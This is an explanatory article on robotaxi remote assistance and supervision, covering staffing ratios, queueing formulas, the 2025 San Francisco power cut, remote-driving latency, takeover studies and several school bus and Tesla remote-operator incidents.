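Rare events make this problem worse, since a release may be out of date before it has driven enough miles to measure its rate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles automated cars would need to drive to prove they were safe. For a record with no events, it used essentially the rule of three. To measure a rate to within 20%, it used the square-root shortcut, which requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 events.

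The table applies both calculations to the invented robotaxi log from earlier and to Kalra and Paddock's rates for American drivers.

| Event | Average miles per event | Event-free miles to show the rate is no higher | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sends a request | 10 | 30 | 960 |
| Answer changes the car's plan | 83 | 250 | 8,000 |
| Operator moves the car remotely | 5,000 | 15,000 | 480,000 |
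| Field staff recover the car | 20,000 | 60,000 | 1.9 million |
| Reported injury (human drivers) | 1.3 million | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death (human drivers) | 92 million | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

For the invented fleet, which drives 100,000 miles a month, measuring the request rate would take a morning, but measuring the rate of field recoveries would take about a year and a half. The fleet's software would almost certainly change in that time. Both durations are minimums because they assume that events don't cluster.

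Showing that one rate is lower than another can take even more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that if automated cars' true death rate per mile were 20% lower than human drivers', the cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at the usual confidence level. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover that distance.

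Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 test cars. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months and the 125 million miles needed for injuries in about seven months. The report's warning that test fleets could not collect this much evidence is therefore out of date for injuries. At the same pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car, which is stricter than how engineers usually judge a system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of a reply to their report, argues for assessing how much road miles add to the evidence a developer already had, such as the precautions taken in design. Later work by the same group allows for changes to the car or its use, so the evidence for a new software release need not start from zero. The post concedes that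 strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

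## How many vehicles one remote operator can cover

Companies seldom publish how often their cars need help, but Waymo has published how many remote assistance agents it keeps on duty. In February 2026 it had about 70 working worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio puts a rough upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting, but it doesn't measure how often people step in, although commentators often quote it as if it did.

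### Four ratios for one service

The ratio of one agent to 43 cars counts Waymo's whole fleet, including cars charging in a depot. The number of cars on the road matters more for staffing, and Waymo's mileage gives a rough estimate of it. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles in an average hour. At average speeds of 12 to 15 mph, including waits at red lights, covering that distance takes roughly 1,600 to 2,000 cars, or 23 to 28 per agent.

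A company employs far more operators than it has on duty, because staffing one desk around the clock takes several people. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks, according to Interiano. That averages 42 hours a week, so covering all 168 hours takes four people per desk, before allowing for breaks, holidays and training. If Waymo used the same pattern, its 70 desks would take 280 people, and in practice probably more than 300. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* incorrectly reports that Waymo employs only 70 remote agents, which is the number on duty at one time.

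Regulators can also cap how many vehicles one operator covers. China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis but has since loosened the rule, according to the website Human Progress.

| Ratio | How to calculate it | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty to whole fleet | Waymo: 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
| Operators on duty to vehicles on the road | Waymo: 1,600 to 2,000 (estimate) ÷ 70 | 23 to 28 |
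| Total operators employed to whole fleet | Waymo: 3,000 ÷ about 300 (estimate) | About 10 |
| Legal maximum | China's former rule | About 3 |

Citing one employee per 10 cars makes Waymo look heavily staffed, while citing one agent per 43 makes it look lightly staffed. Comparing either figure with the Chinese limit would be misleading, because the limit set only the minimum staffing required by law, and a company could employ more people.

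Waymo's fleet has since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. Dividing that fleet by February's 70 agents gives one agent to 64 vehicles, but the two counts were taken nine months apart. Waymo would need about 105 agents to keep the February ratio.

In the letter to Senator Markey, McNamara said operator-to-vehicle ratios were too confidential to share, but the same letter included both numbers needed to calculate the global average. Waymo may have meant more detailed ratios, such as those for each city at each hour, which would be more informative.

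### What one to 43 does not prove

Human Progress argued that if 70 agents can cover 3,000 vehicles, the system must be handling the vast majority of driving situations on its own, and that the figures refute anyone who still calls the cars remote-controlled. It is right about remote control, since 70 people cannot steer 1,600 cars at once, but the ratio still allows a great deal of remote assistance.

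Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. The cars drive 4 million miles in that time, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. If a request takes 30 seconds and agents spend half their time on requests, each agent handles 60 an hour. The cars could therefore get an answer every 340 ÷ 60 = 5.7 miles, or nearly two per ride.

This is a *staffing ceiling*, the most help the staff could give under those assumptions, not an estimate of the real rate. The ceiling changes a lot with the assumptions, as this table of miles per answered request shows.

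| Average time per request | Agents busy half the time | Agents busy 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.9 miles | 1.1 miles |
| 30 seconds | 5.7 miles | 3.3 miles |
| 2 minutes | 23 miles | 13 miles |

The 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. One of their calls could take as long as dozens of routine answers, so the top row may not fit Waymo, even though McNamara wrote that the average time from a request to the agent's advice is "a matter of seconds".

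The ceiling applies only to requests that people answer. Most of Waymo's requests are resolved before an agent replies, so its cars could be sending requests much more often than once every 5.7 miles.

State data now allow a comparison with a figure closer to the real rate. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collects data separately from the DMV. According to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in 33.3 million California miles from July to September 2026. Hubbard describes these as stops where Waymo's remote team helps a car. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides.

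That is 36 times rarer than the 30-second ceiling allows, but the two numbers don't cover the same events. The quarterly stop figures presumably leave out answers to cars that were still moving and checks on whether a cabin is clean, and they may also leave out short stops. When the CPUC first considered collecting such data, it described stoppages as cases where cars have stopped and are "not moving when they should be", and Waymo's filing on the San Francisco power cut counted only stops of at least two minutes. If the quarterly figures use a similar threshold, they omit all the cars that got an answer within seconds.

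The figure could also overstate how often cars need help. Waymo noted in a footnote to its power-cut filing that, without an expert reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the assistance to proceed. One stop per 206 miles is still the best public evidence of how often Waymo's remote staff help a stationary car, and much better evidence than the staffing ratio.

Waymo's staff of 70 agents also seems large for this workload. California's stops came to about 73 an hour, which would keep only two or three agents busy even at two minutes each. Waymo operates in other states too, but its agents must either do a lot of work that these figures omit or spend much of their time waiting. Both are likely. Some agents have to be spare in an average hour so that passengers don't wait too long in a busy one.

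Hubbard's figures are also relevant to McNamara's claim that requests do not grow in proportion to miles. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Waymo's California mileage rose 18% and its rides fell 3%, while stops with remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. These stops therefore grew in proportion to miles, even though nearly half the miles were without a rider. Two quarters are too few to show that the improvement McNamara described has ended, and total requests may have changed at a different rate from stops.

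### How many operators a fleet needs

To decide how many operators to put on duty, a company needs to know how often requests arrive, how long each takes to handle and how long a car can be left waiting. Telephone companies had the same problem with switchboards a century ago. Call centres still use the formula that solved it, *Erlang C*, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang.

Suppose a robotaxi company has 200 cars on the road, averaging 12 mph, and each needs an answer from a remote operator every 10 miles. The fleet covers a total of 2,400 miles each hour, so operators receive 240 requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour, the *load* is 240 ÷ 120 = 2, enough work to keep two operators constantly busy.

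Two operators would still not be enough. Requests arrive at irregular intervals, and any time the two spend waiting for one is lost, so the queue would tend to grow without limit. For *c* operators and a load of *a*, the Erlang C formula gives the share of requests that have to wait:

C = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*), and S is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. With three operators and a load of 2, X is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 = 4 and S is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so 4 ÷ 9 or 44% of requests have to wait. The average wait over all requests is C × *h* ÷ (*c* − *a*), where *h* is the handling time, and the share that wait longer than a time *t* is C × e^(−(*c* − *a*)*t* ÷ *h*).

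| Operators on duty | Cars on the road per operator | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | The queue keeps growing | No limit | No limit |
| 3 | 67 | 44% | 13 seconds | 32% |
| 4 | 50 | 17% | 2.6 seconds | 9% |
| 5 | 40 | 6% | 0.6 seconds | 2% |

To answer at least 95% of requests within 10 seconds, the company needs five operators, each busy only 40% of the time. If better software halved how often the cars needed help, three operators would meet the same target, and the ratio would rise from 40 cars per operator to 67.

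The ratio can also rise just because the fleet grows. If the company expands to 2,000 cars that need help as often as before, the load is 20, and 25 operators meet the target. Each now covers 80 cars instead of 40. Large groups of operators are more efficient because a burst of requests from one part of the city often coincides with a lull elsewhere. A growing company may therefore report twice as many cars per operator without having improved its software.

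This advantage depends on every operator being able to take any request. If the 2,000-car company split its staff into ten teams, each responsible for 200 cars, it would need 50 operators again. Waymo's agents work from a common pool, but according to McNamara each request goes only to someone certified for that type, so the pool for a difficult request is smaller than 70.

Erlang C also assumes that every request waits until somebody answers it, but Waymo's cars often resolve the problem first, which shortens the queue. The formula further assumes that requests arrive independently, which they don't in the conditions that worry cities most.

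### The fan-out formula

Roboticists had a simpler way to estimate how many machines one person could manage, which they called *fan-out*. It uses two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it going again. The formula is:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the 200-car example, a car drives 10 miles at 12 mph between requests, so the neglect time is 50 minutes, or 3,000 seconds. With an interaction time of 30 seconds, the fan-out is 3,000 ÷ 30 + 1 = 101. While one car drives itself for 50 minutes, the operator has time to help 100 others, and the added 1 counts the first car.

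The queueing calculation allowed only 40 cars per operator because it accounts for waiting, which fan-out ignores. Fan-out assumes that cars need help one after another, with no gaps or overlaps, so the operator is never idle. At 101 cars per operator, two operators would cover the fleet of 200, and the queue would keep growing. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit that is too high to use for staffing.

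The formula still shows what would raise or lower the ratio. Interaction time must include the time needed to understand the scene, and if that adds another 30 seconds, fan-out falls from 101 to 51. Fan-out is also the inverse of the share of time a car spends under assistance, so Cruise's 2–4% would have meant a fan-out of 25 to 50. For Waymo's California stops, one every 206 miles at 12 mph and 30 seconds each, the formula gives more than 2,000 cars per operator. Nobody would run a service at that ratio, which again suggests that something other than the average number of stops determines Waymo's staffing.

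### Why watching takes more people than answering

Everything so far assumes that operators wait for requests from the cars. If they have to watch the cars and notice problems themselves, neglect time shrinks to the interval between glances at each car.

Suppose an operator must check each car every 10 seconds and each look takes 2 seconds. The neglect time is 8 seconds, so fan-out is 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5 cars. But a car at 25 mph travels about 110 metres in 10 seconds and could hit someone before the next check. An operator responsible for preventing collisions would therefore have to watch a single car continuously, as a test driver does.

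Improving the driving software barely changes how many cars an operator can watch, because the operator still has to look at each one just as often to catch errors the software has missed. An operator who only answers requests can cover about twice as many cars if they go twice as far between requests.

An operator who takes over one vehicle also has to stop overseeing the others, so the service may need extra operators to cover them. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier paper that put the maximum at one extra operator for each remaining vehicle, which would eliminate any saving in staff until the intervention was over.

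American companies mostly avoid the problem by relying on the software to detect when a car needs help. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the system assigns them to it, according to Steakley. Nalevanko, who replied for Zoox, wrote that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but that its tacticians are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. One operator can monitor the state of many cars this way, but can't supervise the driving of each one.

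China's former limit of three vehicles per operator is in the range one would expect if operators had to watch the vehicles. However, Human Progress attributes the rule partly to worry about the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, so it was probably not based only on how many vehicles a person can watch. The limit is also a poor measure of the technology, because Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, three of China's robotaxi companies, could have had software of very different quality and still needed the same number of operators per vehicle. The same rule would have required Waymo to have 1,000 operators on duty for its whole fleet in February 2026, instead of 70, with no change in how the cars drove.

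### The San Francisco power cut

On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge in the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

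This can happen quickly in the invented fleet of 200 cars. Its five operators can answer at most 600 requests an hour, and normally receive 240. If requests triple to 720 an hour while the number of cars and operators stays the same, the queue grows by 120 an hour. After one hour, a car that sends a request will wait about 12 minutes for an answer, or less if some of the cars ahead of it resolve their problems without help.

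Waymo has not published the number of requests, but a rough calculation suggests that the number alone should not have overwhelmed its staff. If the cars had requested confirmation at all 7,000 signals, surely an overestimate, and had made every crossing in the 3.6 hours between the first fire call to the substation and the time Waymo suspended its service, they would have sent about 1,900 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, these would have occupied 16 agents. If each had taken two minutes because the agent had to make sense of a gridlocked junction, they would have occupied 65. With a staff of about 70, as in February, hardly anyone would have been free to help cars in other cities. Longer handling times may have strained the staff as much as the extra requests did, and bunching within those hours would have added to the strain.

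The delays reached the emergency services, as SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes:

- Firefighters on their way to the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- A stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had been sent out at 5:14 p.m. The crew's colleagues called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
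- Another car blocked a fire engine heading for a working fire in Chinatown. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city had first warned the companies to avoid the area.

Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. The city believes the true number was higher because staff were too busy to record every incident.

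Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Stopping new rides reduces future requests but doesn't free cars already stuck, so it works best early. Nalevanko wrote that Zoox tracks how busy its tacticians are in real time and will withdraw robotaxis from service or bring in more staff if needed. This approach is sensible, but Zoox would need to act within minutes in a power cut.

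In all, people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars, according to an account of a March 2026 hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo had only 829 cars operating in the area, so the account's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be a misreading of Waymo's count of stops.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The causes overlap, however, because the cars stopped as Waymo's engineers had designed them to, in order to request confirmation. The company had introduced this precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and it became a hazard once hundreds of cars were relying on it at the same time.

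Waymo described the outage as a challenge of unusual magnitude, and the city told residents to stay at home. But there had been signs of a shortage of people to answer the phone before then. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

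Afterwards, Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduced the number of requests, which is probably cheaper than adding staff, since agents hired for the worst day of the year would have little to do on the others. It also removed a check that Waymo once thought worthwhile, so the safety of the change depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions alone. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives said the company had also trained more hotline staff and begun sorting problems by urgency.

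The SFCTA reported that the representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when capacity would increase. Waymo had published the global numbers behind the figure of one to 43 two weeks earlier, but they would have been of little use to the supervisors. The supervisors needed to know how many people could answer calls about San Francisco on a bad evening, and how long a fire crew would have to wait.

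The engineering professor Missy Cummings argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A minimum number of operators per car would be easy to enforce but might not solve the problem, because a company could meet it and still have operators without the right certification or cars that sent too many requests. San Francisco has instead asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and exercises to test them. Setting a maximum waiting time for companies to meet in these exercises would more directly address what went wrong in December.

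### One person, several requests

When requests outnumber free operators, a service can make the extra cars wait or ask each operator to handle several at once. Colley and colleagues tested the second option in a simulator called ROADS. Each of the 23 participants guided automated cars past motorway roadworks, with one to four cars sending requests at the same time, and had two minutes to get every car through.

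The participants used three ways of guiding the cars, all of which left the steering and braking to the software:

- In *waypoint guidance*, the participant clicked on a series of points and the software joined them into a path.
- In *trajectory guidance*, the participant drew the path by dragging the mouse.
- In *path planning*, the software proposed up to three paths and the participant chose one.

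Each car had to travel 600 metres and had already planned the first 200. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least ten drawn paths, seven sets of waypoints, or three choices among proposed paths to cover the remaining 400 metres. The method therefore determined much of the interaction time.

Path planning, in which participants chose from the software's proposals, produced the best results. With it, participants left cars waiting for the least time and missed the fewest requests, and they kept the cars closer to the middle of the lane. They rated its workload at 6.1 on a 20-point scale, compared with 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing paths. Performance with drawing got much worse as the number of cars increased.

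Workload rose with the number of requests, from 5.5 for one car to 7.8 for two, 8.9 for three and 9.5 for four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable, since performance diverged noticeably beyond three.

One operator may still be able to cover more than three cars, because few are likely to need help at once. In the earlier example, each car needs 30 seconds of help every 50 minutes. If one operator covered 40 such cars alone and answered requests one at a time, four or more cars would be waiting for or receiving help less than 3% of the time. This would happen even less often if operators shared a pool of cars, because each request would go to whoever was free. The four-car trials are therefore closer to a power cut, when many cars need help at once, than to normal operation.

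The results are also likely to be optimistic. The participants averaged 24 years old and worked in short, separate trials, so fatigue had little time to build up, and the simulated link had no delay. None had done the job before, though, and trained operators might do better. The biggest simplification was that the software always offered at least one path that worked. On real roads every proposed path may be wrong, so Colley and colleagues recommend path planning as the normal method, with waypoints for cases where the operator has to find a route.

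## How well remote operators and in-car supervisors intervene

Remote operators can intervene poorly even when a service has plenty of them. They join a situation after it has developed and know it only through their screens. In-car supervisors see the road directly and feel how the car is moving, but they can help only if they are paying attention when something goes wrong.

### What a remote operator can't see or feel

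According to *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), remote drivers have a narrower view than people in the driver's seat and can't feel the forces on the vehicle or hear what is around it. Video also lacks depth, so it is hard to judge an obstacle's distance. Darkness and sun glare make the picture worse, and images distort at the edges or where software joins the views from several cameras.

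Technology can replace some of this. Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely in Las Vegas, gives each driver three screens, plays traffic noise from outside the car through headphones, and makes the steering wheel push back as a real one would. The screens also show the car's predicted path, with an extra metre marked on each side, and how hard the car is braking and cornering. But a remote driver has to look at a screen to know how hard the car is braking, while someone in the car would feel it.

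Kuczma and colleagues tested whether a better display helps remote drivers. Eighteen people remotely drove a car-sized vehicle around a 40-metre course in a car park, with a parking space, a tight turn, an obstacle and a stop line. Each person drove it once with ordinary camera views, once with a 3D picture from lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and once with a front camera view alongside a lidar view from above. They finished faster with the combined display and found it easier to use.

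The result is encouraging but preliminary. The difference in time only just reached statistical significance, and most of the participants were students with little experience of remote driving. They also sat in the same car park as the vehicle, with a video link that added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, so their connection was much better than a mobile network usually provides.

When remote operators connect, they also need time to work out where the car is, why it has stopped and what the people around it are about to do. A supervisor in the car has watched the approach and may already know that the lorry ahead is reversing into a yard. Waymo's agents can rewind the footage to find this out, but the car stands still while they watch. A narrow question from the car can save time, though the agent may then look only at the part of the scene the question concerns.

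### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way figures from the companies in 2026. The last column gives the distance a car would travel in that time at 25 mph.

| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 1.1–1.6 m |
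| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 5.6 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 1.7 m |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | 2.8 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.2 m |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 ms | 3.4 m |
| Motional, operator to car | 80 ms | 0.9 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 3.7 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Tesla's omission matters more because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that openly lets remote operators drive its cars.

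Remote drivers face delay in both directions. Suppose the link takes 150 ms each way and the car starts to drift to the right. The driver sees the drift 150 ms late and steers left, but the command takes another 150 ms to reach the car. The video of the car straightening up also arrives late, so the driver steers left for too long and then has to steer back. At walking pace these errors are small, but at higher speeds the car may weave from side to side.

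The senator's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a latency limit for remote assistance.

Advice can tolerate much more delay, especially if the car is stationary. The danger is that the scene changes between when the operator sees it and when the car acts. The operator's thinking time usually adds far more to this gap than network latency does. If a Waymo agent takes five seconds to answer and the latency is the same in both directions, the car gets the answer 5.3 seconds after sending the picture to a US agent, or 5.5 seconds for an overseas agent.

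The extra 0.2 seconds of delay on Waymo's overseas link is unlikely to matter much when staff are advising a stationary car, although the senator's office argues that it is a safety risk. The office's concern about driving licences is more convincing. About half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work overseas and need only a local licence, so they may know less about American road rules. Training could make up for this.

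If the link fails or becomes too slow, many of the companies' cars are designed to reach a minimal risk condition on their own, typically at the side of the road. The senator's office points out that this assumes the car can get there without remote help.

### The Vay study

Some of the most detailed evidence on remote drivers' mistakes comes from Vay's training drives. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 14,292 km (8,880 miles) that 25 trainees drove remotely in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Hans works for Vay. All the trainees had held a driving licence for at least two years and completed Vay's standard training programme. They drove on public streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and without rain, snow or ice.

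A safety driver sat in every car. The trainees announced what they were about to do, and the safety driver took over if a trainee did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation. The study covers only takeovers that followed a trainee's error, not those caused by technical failures or other road users.

There were 183 such takeovers, or one every 78 km (49 miles) and about every three and a half hours of driving. The counts below come from the percentages Hans and Adamy published.

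| Reason for the takeover | Number |
|---|---|
| Reacted too late to other road users or obstacles | 69 |
| Was leaving the lane | 41 |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 |
| Misjudged a light that turned red on the approach | 14 |
| Other | 24 |

The takeover rate fell sharply over the trainees' first 400 km and then levelled off. The table's top three reasons led to 145 takeovers, and 110 of them happened in the trainees' first 200 km, which made up only 29% of the distance driven. For these three reasons combined, safety drivers took over once every 38 km in the first 200 km and once every 290 km after that.

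Many of the early mistakes seem to come from not feeling how the car is moving. In 25 of the 27 cases where new trainees braked too late, they had seen the sign or light and called it out, but did not brake enough. When trainees strayed from their lane, they usually strayed to the left, and most of these cases occurred below about 12 mph, often at junctions or during turns. Hans and Adamy suggest that latency, weak physical feedback or a distorted sense of space may be responsible.

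About 61% of the late reactions to road users and obstacles happened below 6 mph, because slow driving often took place at complicated junctions. But nine of the 14 red-light cases happened above 19 mph, when the trainee had less time to decide whether to stop.

The study may overstate how much the trainees learned. All 25 contributed to the first 200 km, but only 18 did between 200 and 500 km, and 16 after that. If the weakest trainees left, the average would have improved without anyone learning anything. Safety drivers may also have become more relaxed with trainees they knew. But average speed rose from 11 to 14 mph with experience, so the trainees had not simply become more cautious.

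Some of the most striking improvements are based on very few events. Takeovers for leaving the lane in a slow turn fell from one every 197 km to one every 5,080 km, but the second figure comes from only two takeovers.

Hans and Adamy acknowledge they can't tell how many of the mistakes would have become dangerous without a takeover. The study doesn't measure how good the safety drivers were, because it doesn't count the mistakes they missed. It also excludes lost connections, a problem a driver in the seat would never have, if these count as technical failures.

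Neither this study nor the experiment by Kuczma and colleagues had a comparison group in the driver's seat, so they don't establish how much worse people drive from a remote station. To measure that, researchers would need to have the same people drive the same route from the driver's seat and from the remote station, in random order.

### How quickly people in the car take over

Researchers have studied the speed of in-car takeovers in much more detail, mostly for Level 3 systems. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

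The review cites a 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases. Average takeover times in the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 79 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Drivers in real cars seem to respond faster than participants in simulator studies. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from a separate set of 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. If these were mainly test drivers, who are paid to watch the road, that would explain much of the gap, since simulator participants are often reading or watching a video when they are asked to take over.

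Takeover time also depends on traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. In another experiment, after reading, young drivers took 3.61 seconds and older drivers took 4.33 seconds.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because some drivers take much longer than others. Giving everyone more time helps up to a point, but Liang and colleagues found that takeovers get worse when the warning time is unnecessarily long. One study in their review suggests that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

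These times don't include noticing the problem, because they are measured from the car's takeover alert, which a Level 2 system often doesn't give. They also end at the driver's first input, which could be the wrong one.

A remote assistant's response time is not directly comparable to an in-car supervisor's takeover time, because the assistant usually helps a car that has stopped or can safely stop, while the supervisor may have only a few seconds to prevent a collision. Waymo says its agents give advice within "a matter of seconds" of a request on average, which may be no longer than a slow takeover.

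### When the supervisor stops watching

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer jump around a dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed a noticeably larger share of these jumps after the first half hour.

Supervising a self-driving car is similar to supervising a trainee, and it gets harder as the software improves because interventions become rarer. The safety drivers in the Vay study had to correct a trainee about once every three and a half hours. Tesla owners who log their drives report a critical disengagement about once every 1,950 miles, or once every 65 hours at an average of 30 mph.

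The best-known failure of in-car supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly.

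The test driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. At 40 mph a car travels 18 metres in a second and needs more than 20 metres to brake to a stop, so braking could no longer have prevented the collision. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, far less than any average takeover time in the review. Tempe police concluded that a driver who was watching the road could have avoided the crash.

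The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the driver's distraction, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its test drivers and keep them attentive. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A second person might have noticed that the driver was looking at a phone.

A driver who intervenes may still not prevent a crash. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

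Remote assistants don't have to watch for rare faults, because the car alerts them. But they can't help with a problem the car doesn't detect. A remote assistant waiting for requests could not have saved Herzberg, because the software did not detect the danger in time to request help.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop.

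An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

In this case the software correctly stopped and requested help, but the remote assistant made the outcome worse. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help.

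The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. The senator's office asked whether latency or the lack of a US driving licence might have played a part. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan. An agent there would have had Waymo's faster link, and the licence exemption applies to overseas staff. The stop arms also stayed out the whole time, so even a slightly delayed image should have shown them.

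Other traffic may have misled the agent. After the Waymo stopped, four cars passed the bus before the agent answered, and a fifth then followed the Waymo past it. All five drivers broke the law even though they could see the bus directly, so being there in person does not guarantee a better decision.

Better remote staff would solve only part of the problem, because Waymo's software has also illegally passed stopped school buses without any known remote error. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles. Another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event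 involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The first two became public in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the third. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the last two.

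| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed | Operator field marked "remote" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | Yes |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph | Yes |

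The damage was mostly minor. The only person known to have been hurt was the safety monitor in the July 2025 crash, who had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. That crash happened even though the car had both a monitor on board and a remote driver.

In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over, according to Motorhead. These operators caused collisions where the cars would otherwise only have been delayed. Sometimes waiting would have caused little disruption. The Houston car, for example, was on a dead-end residential road, where it would probably have inconvenienced few people until someone came to fetch it.

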